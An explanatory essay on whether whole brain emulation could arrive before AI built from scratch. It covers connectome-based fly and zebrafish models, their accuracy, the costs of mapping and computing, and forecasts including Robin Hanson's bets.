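The adult fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a very simple model of its brain has made better predictions. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from the connectome of one fly, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The researchers used existing software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others.

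They made every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire cell, with settings from earlier studies, and assumed that neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. The effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ depends only on the number of synapses between them, $n_{ij}$:

$$w_{ij} = \pm\, 0.275\ \text{mV} \times n_{ij}$$

In the model, one spike arriving through 100 synapses raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 4 millivolts. The voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire, so it needs two such spikes close together.

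The value 0.275 is the only number the researchers fitted. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. The researchers chose the value so that MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the sugar-tasting neurons fired 100 times a second.

With that set, they could stimulate or silence any neuron in the model and see how MN9 responded. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled them randomly, so the response depended on the wiring.

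The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. Taste neurons called Ir94e were thought to attract flies to weakly salty food. In the model, they inhibited feeding, but not enough to stop it when the sugar signal was strong. The researchers used light to activate these neurons in living flies and found the same result.

The model was also tested on grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses activated that neuron, although anyone reading the wiring map would expect both to do so. Recordings from living flies showed the same result. The other group apparently fails because it also excites neurons that inhibit the target, but nobody has yet tested this explanation.

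The model's omissions plausibly explain most of its failures. An inhibitory neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies, possibly by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model, neurons never fire unless stimulated, so Phantom has no activity to silence. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on peptides, which the model leaves out.

This is good evidence for Hanson's view, at least for reflexes. Shiu and colleagues needed to know which cells detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, plus one known response to set their constant, but not how the neurons in between turn taste into movement. However, they mostly tested which neurons matter and in which direction. They don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and its connections never change, so it can't learn.

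### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Press reports have made the model sound more accurate than the paper does. Futurism wrote that the model predicted the motor behaviour of the simulated fly with 95 per cent accuracy. In the paper, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct overall, and these predictions were about real flies.

The higher number may come from one large experiment in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them produced some. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

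But most neurons in a fly's brain have nothing to do with lifting the proboscis. Always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 per cent. A fairer summary is that the model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis and wrongly predicted movement for one other type. It wrongly predicted movement for five more when the researchers stimulated the simulated neurons at 200 spikes a second instead of 50.

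Shiu and colleagues point out the imbalance and report 84 per cent accuracy without this experiment, or about 49 of the other 58 predictions. That is still impressive for a model with one fitted number. But the figure covers a few circuits for feeding and grooming, and nobody has measured the model's accuracy for the rest of the brain.

### Using a circuit's job to set its cells

If treating all neurons as identical is too crude, modellers need settings for each type of neuron. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, derived these settings from a guess about what the circuit is for.

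A fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit in columns, one for each point in the scene. The researchers extended the wiring they had for a few columns to 721 columns, or about 45,000 neurons. They used gene activity to work out which connections excite and which inhibit. They didn't know how fast each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between one type and another. Shiu and colleagues counted 734 of these free settings.

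Lappalainen and colleagues found the settings by training the whole network to detect motion. They showed it clips from an animated film and adjusted the settings by gradient descent until a small added network could work out the direction and speed of movement at each point. The training used no recordings of neurons. Afterwards, many simulated neurons behaved like those in real flies. Some responded to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and the cells known as T4 and T5 responded most strongly to movement in particular directions. With the wrong wiring or the wrong signs, the simulated neurons no longer matched the real ones.

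This result falls between Hanson's position and Byrnes's. The researchers had to know that this part of the brain detects motion, but not how it does so, because training found the settings. Koene wanted roughly this much functional understanding for testing a model hippocampus. Such understanding is easiest to get near the senses and muscles. Nobody could write a training objective for a patch of human cortex that helps someone follow a legal argument.

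When researchers don't know what function a circuit performs, they can train a model on the animal's behaviour instead. Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies. In some pairs, they had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male. They trained a network to predict the male's movements and song from what he saw, silencing the unit that matched any neuron type silenced in the fly. Although the training data contained no neural recordings, the network's units predicted recordings from living neurons with a correlation of 35 per cent, which is still far from a working copy.

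### Flies in simulated bodies

In 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

Much of Eon's simulated fly came from earlier work. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain is based on the 2024 model, whose lead researcher, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly v2, developed by engineers in Lausanne, and runs in the physics program MuJoCo. Eon contributed the link between brain and body, which it had not released when The Decoder reported on the video.

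The neurons that drive a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, which runs through the body much as a spinal cord does. The connectome behind the 2024 model covers only the brain, so it can't contain the circuits that coordinate six legs, and some other program must turn the brain's commands into steps. If the brain model only signals the body to walk or turn, and a ready-made controller moves the legs, then a lifelike gait is evidence about the controller rather than the brain model. The motor neurons for the proboscis, however, are in the brain, and the model has passed real tests of proboscis movement.

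A realistic video can't show how much the brain model contributes. Vaxenburg and colleagues had already built a simulated fly that walks, flies and makes sharp turns, using a trained network with no connectome. Viewers can't tell such systems from Eon's fly by watching, although Wissner-Gross contrasts them.

He also says that the step from fly to mouse is "one of scale, not of kind". That seems wrong, because a mouse depends much more than a fly on what it has learned, and the fly model cannot learn.

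A newer connectome, MaleCNS, includes the wiring between the brain and the legs. It is a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced its publication by the Janelia research campus, Google and others. Within days, people had posted videos of the virtual fly playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber.

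The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind these videos. He reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the projects whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it had learned a single track and couldn't play others, so it hardly used what it saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which attached a flexible trained program to the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by training.

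A program trained to read the activity of many thousands of neurons will extract useful signals from almost any large network. The makers could test whether the fly's wiring matters by shuffling the connections, much as Shiu and colleagues did in their model, and then training again. If the simulated fly plays Doom just as well with shuffled connections, its success comes from the training rather than the fly's wiring.

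Mineault enjoys the demonstrations and thinks some real science may come of them, but he considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. Flies are also a favourable case for this approach, because their wiring varies little between individuals and determines much of what they do.

### How far wiring determines activity

The worm and the fly raise the general question of how much a modeller can predict from knowing every connection but not how each neuron responds.

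Suppose a neuron excites itself through a connection whose strength, 1, is known. How strongly the neuron responds to its input is an unknown number $g$, called its gain:

$$x(t+1) = g \times 1 \times x(t)$$

If $g$ is 0.9, the activity fades to 12 per cent of its starting value after 20 steps. If $g$ is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold, even though the wiring is identical. Recording the neuron over two steps would give the value of $g$.

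Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out what happens in large networks in a 2025 paper. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the brain, and a "student" network with exactly the same connections but different gains and thresholds. Each neuron's activity $r_i$ followed a rule of roughly this form:

$$r_i(t+1) = \phi\Big(g_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j(t) + b_i\Big)$$

The student network is given the connections $W$ and the general response curve $\phi$, and has to learn each neuron's gain $g_i$ and threshold term $b_i$. When it was trained only to produce the teacher network's overall output, it could succeed while its individual neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. Knowing the connectome often narrowed the possibilities very little.

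But when the student also had to match the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons tended to match as well. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a fixed wiring diagram allows many kinds of activity, and recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which one occurs. The number of neurons required depends more on how many independent patterns the activity contains than on the size of the network. If a million neurons mostly rise and fall together in fifty patterns, recording a few hundred well-chosen neurons might be enough.

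The motion-detecting fly network seems to contradict this, because wiring and a task were enough without any recordings. This probably worked because Lappalainen and colleagues had far fewer unknowns. Two separate settings for each of 45,000 neurons would have made 90,000 unknowns, but they assumed that all cells of a type share the same settings, which left 734. That assumption suits the repeating columns of a fly's eye but would be riskier in a mammal, where neurons of the same type differ.

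This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a large brain. But both networks are artificial, and the student's connections include every route by which the teacher's neurons can influence one another. A map of the worm's synapses does not include every route, because peptides also carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. The same problem affects a plan by Pospisil and colleagues to measure how strongly each fly neuron affects the others. A fly's brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, too many to test, but only 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse. If unconnected neurons have no direct effect on each other, researchers need to test only about two million pairs. In the worm, this approach would have missed RID's strongest effects.

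### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish are the best animals for combining wiring with recordings. They have about 100,000 neurons, and their heads are transparent, so a microscope can film most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a public benchmark from 2025, contains recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one fish over two hours, while it responded to nine kinds of visual stimulus (moving patterns, flashes and shadows). Programs compete to predict what the neurons will do next.

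One program learned directly from video of the brain, without first separating the video into neurons. On a kind of task it hadn't seen in training, it predicted the next moment better than the more distant future. Training it first on two other fish didn't help. The recordings have only about one frame a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

So far ZAPBench tests functional distillation rather than emulation, because the programs use no wiring data. Researchers have also imaged this fish's brain with an electron microscope, and in 2025 they expected to have its connectome in about a year. They could then combine wiring and activity from the same individual, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar recommend on the basis of their theory.

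A smaller experiment suggests that this could work. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds a fish's eyes steady, and set the connection strengths in their model from synapse counts. The model was even simpler than the fly's, with each neuron just adding up its inputs. It correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, as recorded in 20 other fish.

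Behaviour alone is easier to reproduce. The simulated fish simZFish, whose circuit represents whole populations of neurons as single units, can hold its place in a current by watching the scene drift past, and so can a robot built on it. Its makers had already worked out what the relevant types of neuron do, and they built the simulation from that understanding, without a wiring map.

The mouse simulations are impressive mainly for their size. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They could not have copied those synapses from a mouse, because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone had densely mapped was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the brain. They had to fill in the rest from statistics about which cell types and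 regions tend to connect.

This run, like Fudan University's larger one with much simpler neurons, tested the computer more than the model of the brain. Researchers have checked many more predictions from the fly model in living animals than from either of these two models.

### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a standard for when a model counts as an emulation. They rate models on seven features, each on a scale starting at "pure simulation", and set the levels that a "minimal brain emulation" must reach. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. The 2024 fly model is the strongest candidate, and the table compares it with the two ends of each scale.

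| Feature | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Fly model of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wiring** | Random or invented | Complete and verified connectome | Connectome of one fly's brain |
| **Neurons included** | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | About 91 per cent of the brain |
| **Cell types** | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Exciting and inhibiting |
| **Plasticity** | None | Connections strengthen, grow and disappear | None |
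| **Neuron model** | Simple units without spikes | Branching cells with many compartments | Identical integrate-and-fire cells |
| **Neuromodulation** | None | Several interacting systems | None |
| **Timing** | No real sense of time | Microseconds | Fast enough for spikes |

The fly model scores well on wiring and just qualifies as a whole brain, but it gets the lowest rating for plasticity and neuromodulation, so it is not a minimal emulation. BAAIWorm has more realistic cells but includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and the mouse cortex model lacks a measured connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues rated many other models, and none scored highly on every measure. Shiu is one of the raters, so the group is unlikely to be hostile to such models. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish could be three to eight years away.

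A model that meets the standard is the right kind of thing, but its builders would still have to compare it with the animal to see whether it is accurate. Flies offer some demanding tests. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, so researchers could record one fly's habits, scan its brain and see whether the copy turns the same way. They could also test whether a copy of a male fly remembers being rejected by a female, as a real one does. The 2024 model would fail that test however good its wiring, because nothing that happens to it has a lasting effect on it.

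## Whether the route that needs less understanding arrives first

Even if emulation needs less understanding of the brain than AI built from scratch, it may not arrive first, because a project can lack things other than understanding. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum sets out the argument for expecting emulation sooner, though he is sceptical of emulation himself. On this argument, emulation looks much more promising than building a mind from a complete account of human faculties, because it doesn't need a full understanding of the brain, which even optimists don't expect within the next few decades. But trained AI doesn't rest on a complete account either.

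If the parts of a project can go on side by side, the whole takes as long as its slowest part:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{understanding}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{computing}})$$

The route that needs less research could still arrive second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulation needs 15 years of research on cells and 40 years of work on scanning, while AI needs 30 years of research and its computers will be ready in 10. If the work on each route's parts happens at the same time, AI arrives in 30 years and emulation in 40. More money and more people would shorten most of these times, so the order also depends on what people choose to fund.

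### The price of a wiring map

Mapping the first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. That is a 165-fold fall in about forty years, but at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that a budget of about a billion dollars would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

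Mammal brains are also harder to map than those of fish or flies. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check the tracing of a fly neuron, but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. This checking alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

A human map could cost much more than a billion dollars and still be affordable. Schons, who expects software to take over nearly all the checking, extrapolates from the mouse and estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, at today's equipment prices. The 2026 forum post that estimated how large a computer a human emulation would need also gives a figure of around $100 billion with electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion with swollen tissue and light microscopes. The lower figure assumes that engineers can combine the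 best method of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes than have been used with it so far. Even then, scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

Storing the images would also be a burden. Images of a mouse brain would take up about 500 petabytes, or half an exabyte. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so its images would take up about 1,200 exabytes, and software would still have to trace the neurons in them.

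### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Funding specifically for emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times as much.

This gap shows what investors want more than how hard each route is. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, and the sales help pay for the next one. An emulation that doesn't work yet has few customers, though drug researchers might pay for a good model of part of a brain. If companies spent as much on emulation as they do on AI, the comparison might look quite different. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, a fraction of one year's spending on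 AI.

But the field couldn't spend that kind of money quickly. Much of the work depends on skills that people take years to learn in the laboratory, and 500 people can train only so many others at once. The zebrafish project behind ZAPBench has been running since 2019 and has cost more than $10 million. Schons thinks that about $100 million would turn such projects into a production line for small brains, which he considers a necessary step before anyone attempts a mouse brain.

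### What it takes to run one

The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors per human emulation assumes a fairly detailed cell model. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations, and each synapse has a rule for how it weakens and recovers over short periods. Running all of this in real time takes $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, nearly all of them for synapses.

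The forum post then makes three adjustments. Adding lasting plasticity doubles the work. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of 10,000 times a second, cuts the work by a factor of 10 to 50, because most synapses are idle most of the time. Using less precise numbers halves the cost again:

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{19} \times 2}{(10 \text{ to } 50) \times 2} \approx 3 \times 10^{17} \text{ to } 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

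An H100 can do about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ such operations a second, so about 4,000 to 21,000 of them could keep up. Memory is the tighter limit, since the state of every synapse has to be available even when the synapse is inactive. The post estimates that this takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and each processor holds 80 gigabytes, so 37,500 to 62,500 processors would be needed. By the post's own figures, most of the range of 10,000 to 40,000 is too low, unless builders can compress the data or leave out many of the synapses.

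The first emulation could probably get enough computers, so computing is unlikely to be the slowest input. By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, and 1 per cent of those could run between 6 and 40 emulations.

The price of computing matters more for what happens after the first emulation. An emulation running on 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of an emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The price of computing would have to halve five to eight times to close that gap, and by then the same computers would also run AI more cheaply.

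### How far AI can speed up emulation

AI has already helped to make wiring maps cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the fall in the cost per neuron to faster electron microscopes and to software that traces neurons automatically, a recent example of which is Google Research's PATHFINDER. Tracing programs tend to break one neuron into fragments or join two neurons by mistake. PATHFINDER was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, and it scores each proposed join between fragments by how closely the result branches and curves like a real neuron. Schons reports that PATHFINDER reduces human checking about eightyfold.

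Even that wouldn't be enough for a human brain. The experts who corrected the map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. An eightyfold cut would leave almost 4 billion hours, a year's full-time work for nearly two million people. The software has to become good enough to need hardly any checking, and many people in the field expect that it soon will.

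AI methods also help fit the models. New simulation software lets modellers fit a brain model by gradient descent, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. Emulating a mammal will probably require inferring neurons' behaviour from dead tissue, and a program that could do this would help even more. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

He also doubts that all these gains will multiply. The work has dozens of steps, each dependent on the ones before, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. If half of a project's time goes into growing cells, preparing tissue and running microscopes, making everything else instantaneous would only halve the total.

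A more basic problem with relying on AI to speed up emulation is that the more scientific work the AI has to do, the closer AI built from scratch must be to human level by the time emulation arrives. Better tracing software doesn't need anything like human-level AI, but a system that could plan the experiments, work out what a failed simulation was missing and correct it would already be doing much of a scientist's job.

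### What forecasters expected

In the early 2010s, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups about human-level machine intelligence. One question asked for the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to it, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of 2014 discussion notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Respondents could choose several from a list. None of the respondents among the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, but 46 per cent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

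Respondents weren't asked which route would arrive first. Someone could choose emulation because the research might give AI builders useful ideas, even if nobody ever emulated a brain. It is still striking that nobody chose emulation, since respondents could choose more than one answer. This may be partly because so few mainstream AI researchers had thought about emulation.

Sandberg's 2014 model forecast only emulation. Mandelbaum reports that it gave a 50 per cent chance of emulation by 2064. It was a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with different random guesses for the uncertain inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Predicting which route arrives first also requires a date for AI, since Sandberg's model is compatible with AI arriving in 2040 or in 2200.

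In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicted cheap emulations "within perhaps a century" and wrote that AI would be less than halfway to human level when they arrived. On his blog, he estimated that at past rates of progress, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human abilities in a typical part of the field, so a century of progress would cover between a quarter and a half of the distance.

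This forecast hardly depends on Hanson's argument about brain cells. It depends on the speed of AI research. If that research were ten times faster, AI would arrive first however simple brain cells turned out to be. Extrapolating the speed was also uncertain, because the experts Hanson relied on disagreed about whether progress was steady, accelerating or slowing down.

Hanson expected AI to follow emulations fairly soon in calendar time. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI progress correspond to 20 doublings. If emulations appeared halfway through, 10 doublings would remain. An economy run by emulations might double every month, in which case AI would follow in ten months. He still thought the period was long enough to deserve a book, because fast emulations would experience centuries during those months.

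### Hanson's bets

Hanson has also bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that emulations would dominate first. The bet will be settled when machines of at least human-level general intelligence first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if emulations then control more of the machines' computing power than other AI does, and Fox wins if other AI controls more. The loser pays the winner whatever $3,000 invested in a stock market index fund at the time of the bet has become. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then.

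Hanson and Fox added a rule for mixed cases. The winner depends on whether the real machines are closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms like those in AI journals. Brain-like AI would probably count for Fox, since it doesn't copy any particular person's connections. A heavily altered emulation might count for Hanson, who told a reader that anything that started as a working simulation of a particular brain is still an em.

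An even-odds bet implies that Hanson thought his side had at least a 50 per cent chance. (A reader of his blog once asked why his estimate had risen from "5% unconditional" to 80 per cent in three years, but the two aren't comparable if the second was conditional.) He favoured that side because complex, finely adapted systems are hard to create from scratch. Nobody redesigns a bacterium, a city or a legal code from nothing when they can adapt an existing one, and he considers the human mind one of the most intricately adapted systems known.

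This is a good reason to inherit as much as possible from human minds, but emulation isn't the only way to do so. Hanson himself mentions new frameworks that transfer most of the detail from an old system. A language model does something like this when it learns from human writing, which doesn't require scanning a brain.

Hanson later made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett. In autumn 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus had a question by Barnett, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, on whether ems would come before de novo AGI (artificial general intelligence). The 71 people who had made a prediction gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance. The group was small, and users of such a site may be more impressed by AI than most people, but they were asked directly about the order, unlike the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey.

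The same site listed another of his bets, that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters gave him a 1 per cent chance of winning. The bet concerns the weakest part of his forecast, how soon other kinds of AI would become useful.

### What Hanson has said since

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He has since discussed language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose episode notes list a segment on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. If that is his own estimate, it is shorter than his earlier one. The notes also list his doubts that chess and routine benchmarks predict how AI will do in the economy, and a contrast between exponential growth in computing power and steady growth in automation.

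Hanson has become less definite about the form that AI will take. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he expects AI to dominate the economy within the next few centuries, perhaps as brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". That is a weaker claim than the premise of his book, though he doesn't seem to have given up the premise. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he still expected emulations to arrive first as of 2024.

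Whether AI is already more than halfway to human level depends on how one measures the distance. Language models do a very wide range of tasks, but Hanson measures how much work machines have taken over from people, and by that measure AI may have a long way to go. Timing is a bigger problem for his prediction, because if human emulation is at least two decades away, AI would have to stay below the halfway mark for at least that long. It would have to progress much more slowly than it has since he wrote the book.

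### If human-level AI comes first

Schons is enthusiastic about emulation, but even his dates are late. If researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, combining data from many people, so it wouldn't be a copy of anyone.

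The 2026 forum post expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so it concludes that emulation will almost certainly come second. It then asks how soon emulation could follow if advanced AI did all the thinking. The remaining work is physical, and most of it has to happen in order:

| Step | Time | Why it can't go much faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Find out how neurons change with use** | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
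| **Test the method on a mouse** | 2 to 4 months | Someone has to scan a brain, run the copy and compare its behaviour |
| **Scan a human brain** | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The shortest times add up to seven months and the longest to twenty. These totals assume that nothing important goes wrong, but something probably would. For example, a team might destroy a brain in scanning it and only then discover that it should have recorded another protein. The author therefore expects emulation to arrive several years after human-level AI and thinks a gap of only several months is unlikely.

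The first step is to understand the brain's components, as Hanson's route requires, and the post treats this largely as a matter of buying data. Each measurement would record a neuron's type and state, the signals it received, and how its state had changed some time later. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the builders would need. Simulating the molecules could replace some of the experiments, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

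This argument is mostly about how long work on brain tissue takes, so Hanson could be right that emulation requires less understanding than AI and still lose both bets. It also depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. If AI took as long as Hanson has generally expected, Schons's dates would put emulation well ahead of AI, even with another 50 years added to them.

### How emulation could still come first

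Emulation is most likely to arrive first if AI development halts for a long time. If governments agreed to stop training more capable AI but let neuroscience continue, emulation would have until the late 2040s or later to catch up, and researchers could keep using existing tracing and fitting software.

The halt would have to last, however. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving the 22 years from 2026 to 2048 would be

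$$0.95^{22} \approx 0.32$$

The 2048 date is also optimistic. A halt that began only when AI was close to human level could be much shorter, because the AI available by then could do most of the analysis. But governments that feared AI enough to stop it might not welcome thousands of copies of a person running on the same computers. The forum post puts the chance that politics would permit such a halt at only about one in ten, even if emulations turned out to be useful for safety.

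AI could also stall without any agreement. Training might stop producing new abilities before machines can do most human work, and the missing abilities might be the intricate, specialised ones that Hanson thinks people will struggle to reproduce. Investors might then move some of their money to emulation. A billion dollars is between 10 and 50 times what emulation research now receives in a year, so even a small share of AI's funding would transform the field, though not within five years.

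Slow progress is also weaker evidence that emulation is far off than it would be for most technologies. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced machinery, where better lockpicks yield nothing until the lock opens and all the machinery becomes available at once. Similarly, a brain model that is missing one essential process may do nothing useful until someone adds it. Bostrom points out that the amount of warning depends on which technology comes last. If scans and computers were ready and only the cell models were missing, a single discovery could lead to a working emulation very quickly. At present, scanning is nowhere near ready for a human brain, and a project that needed thousands of microscopes would be hard to overlook.
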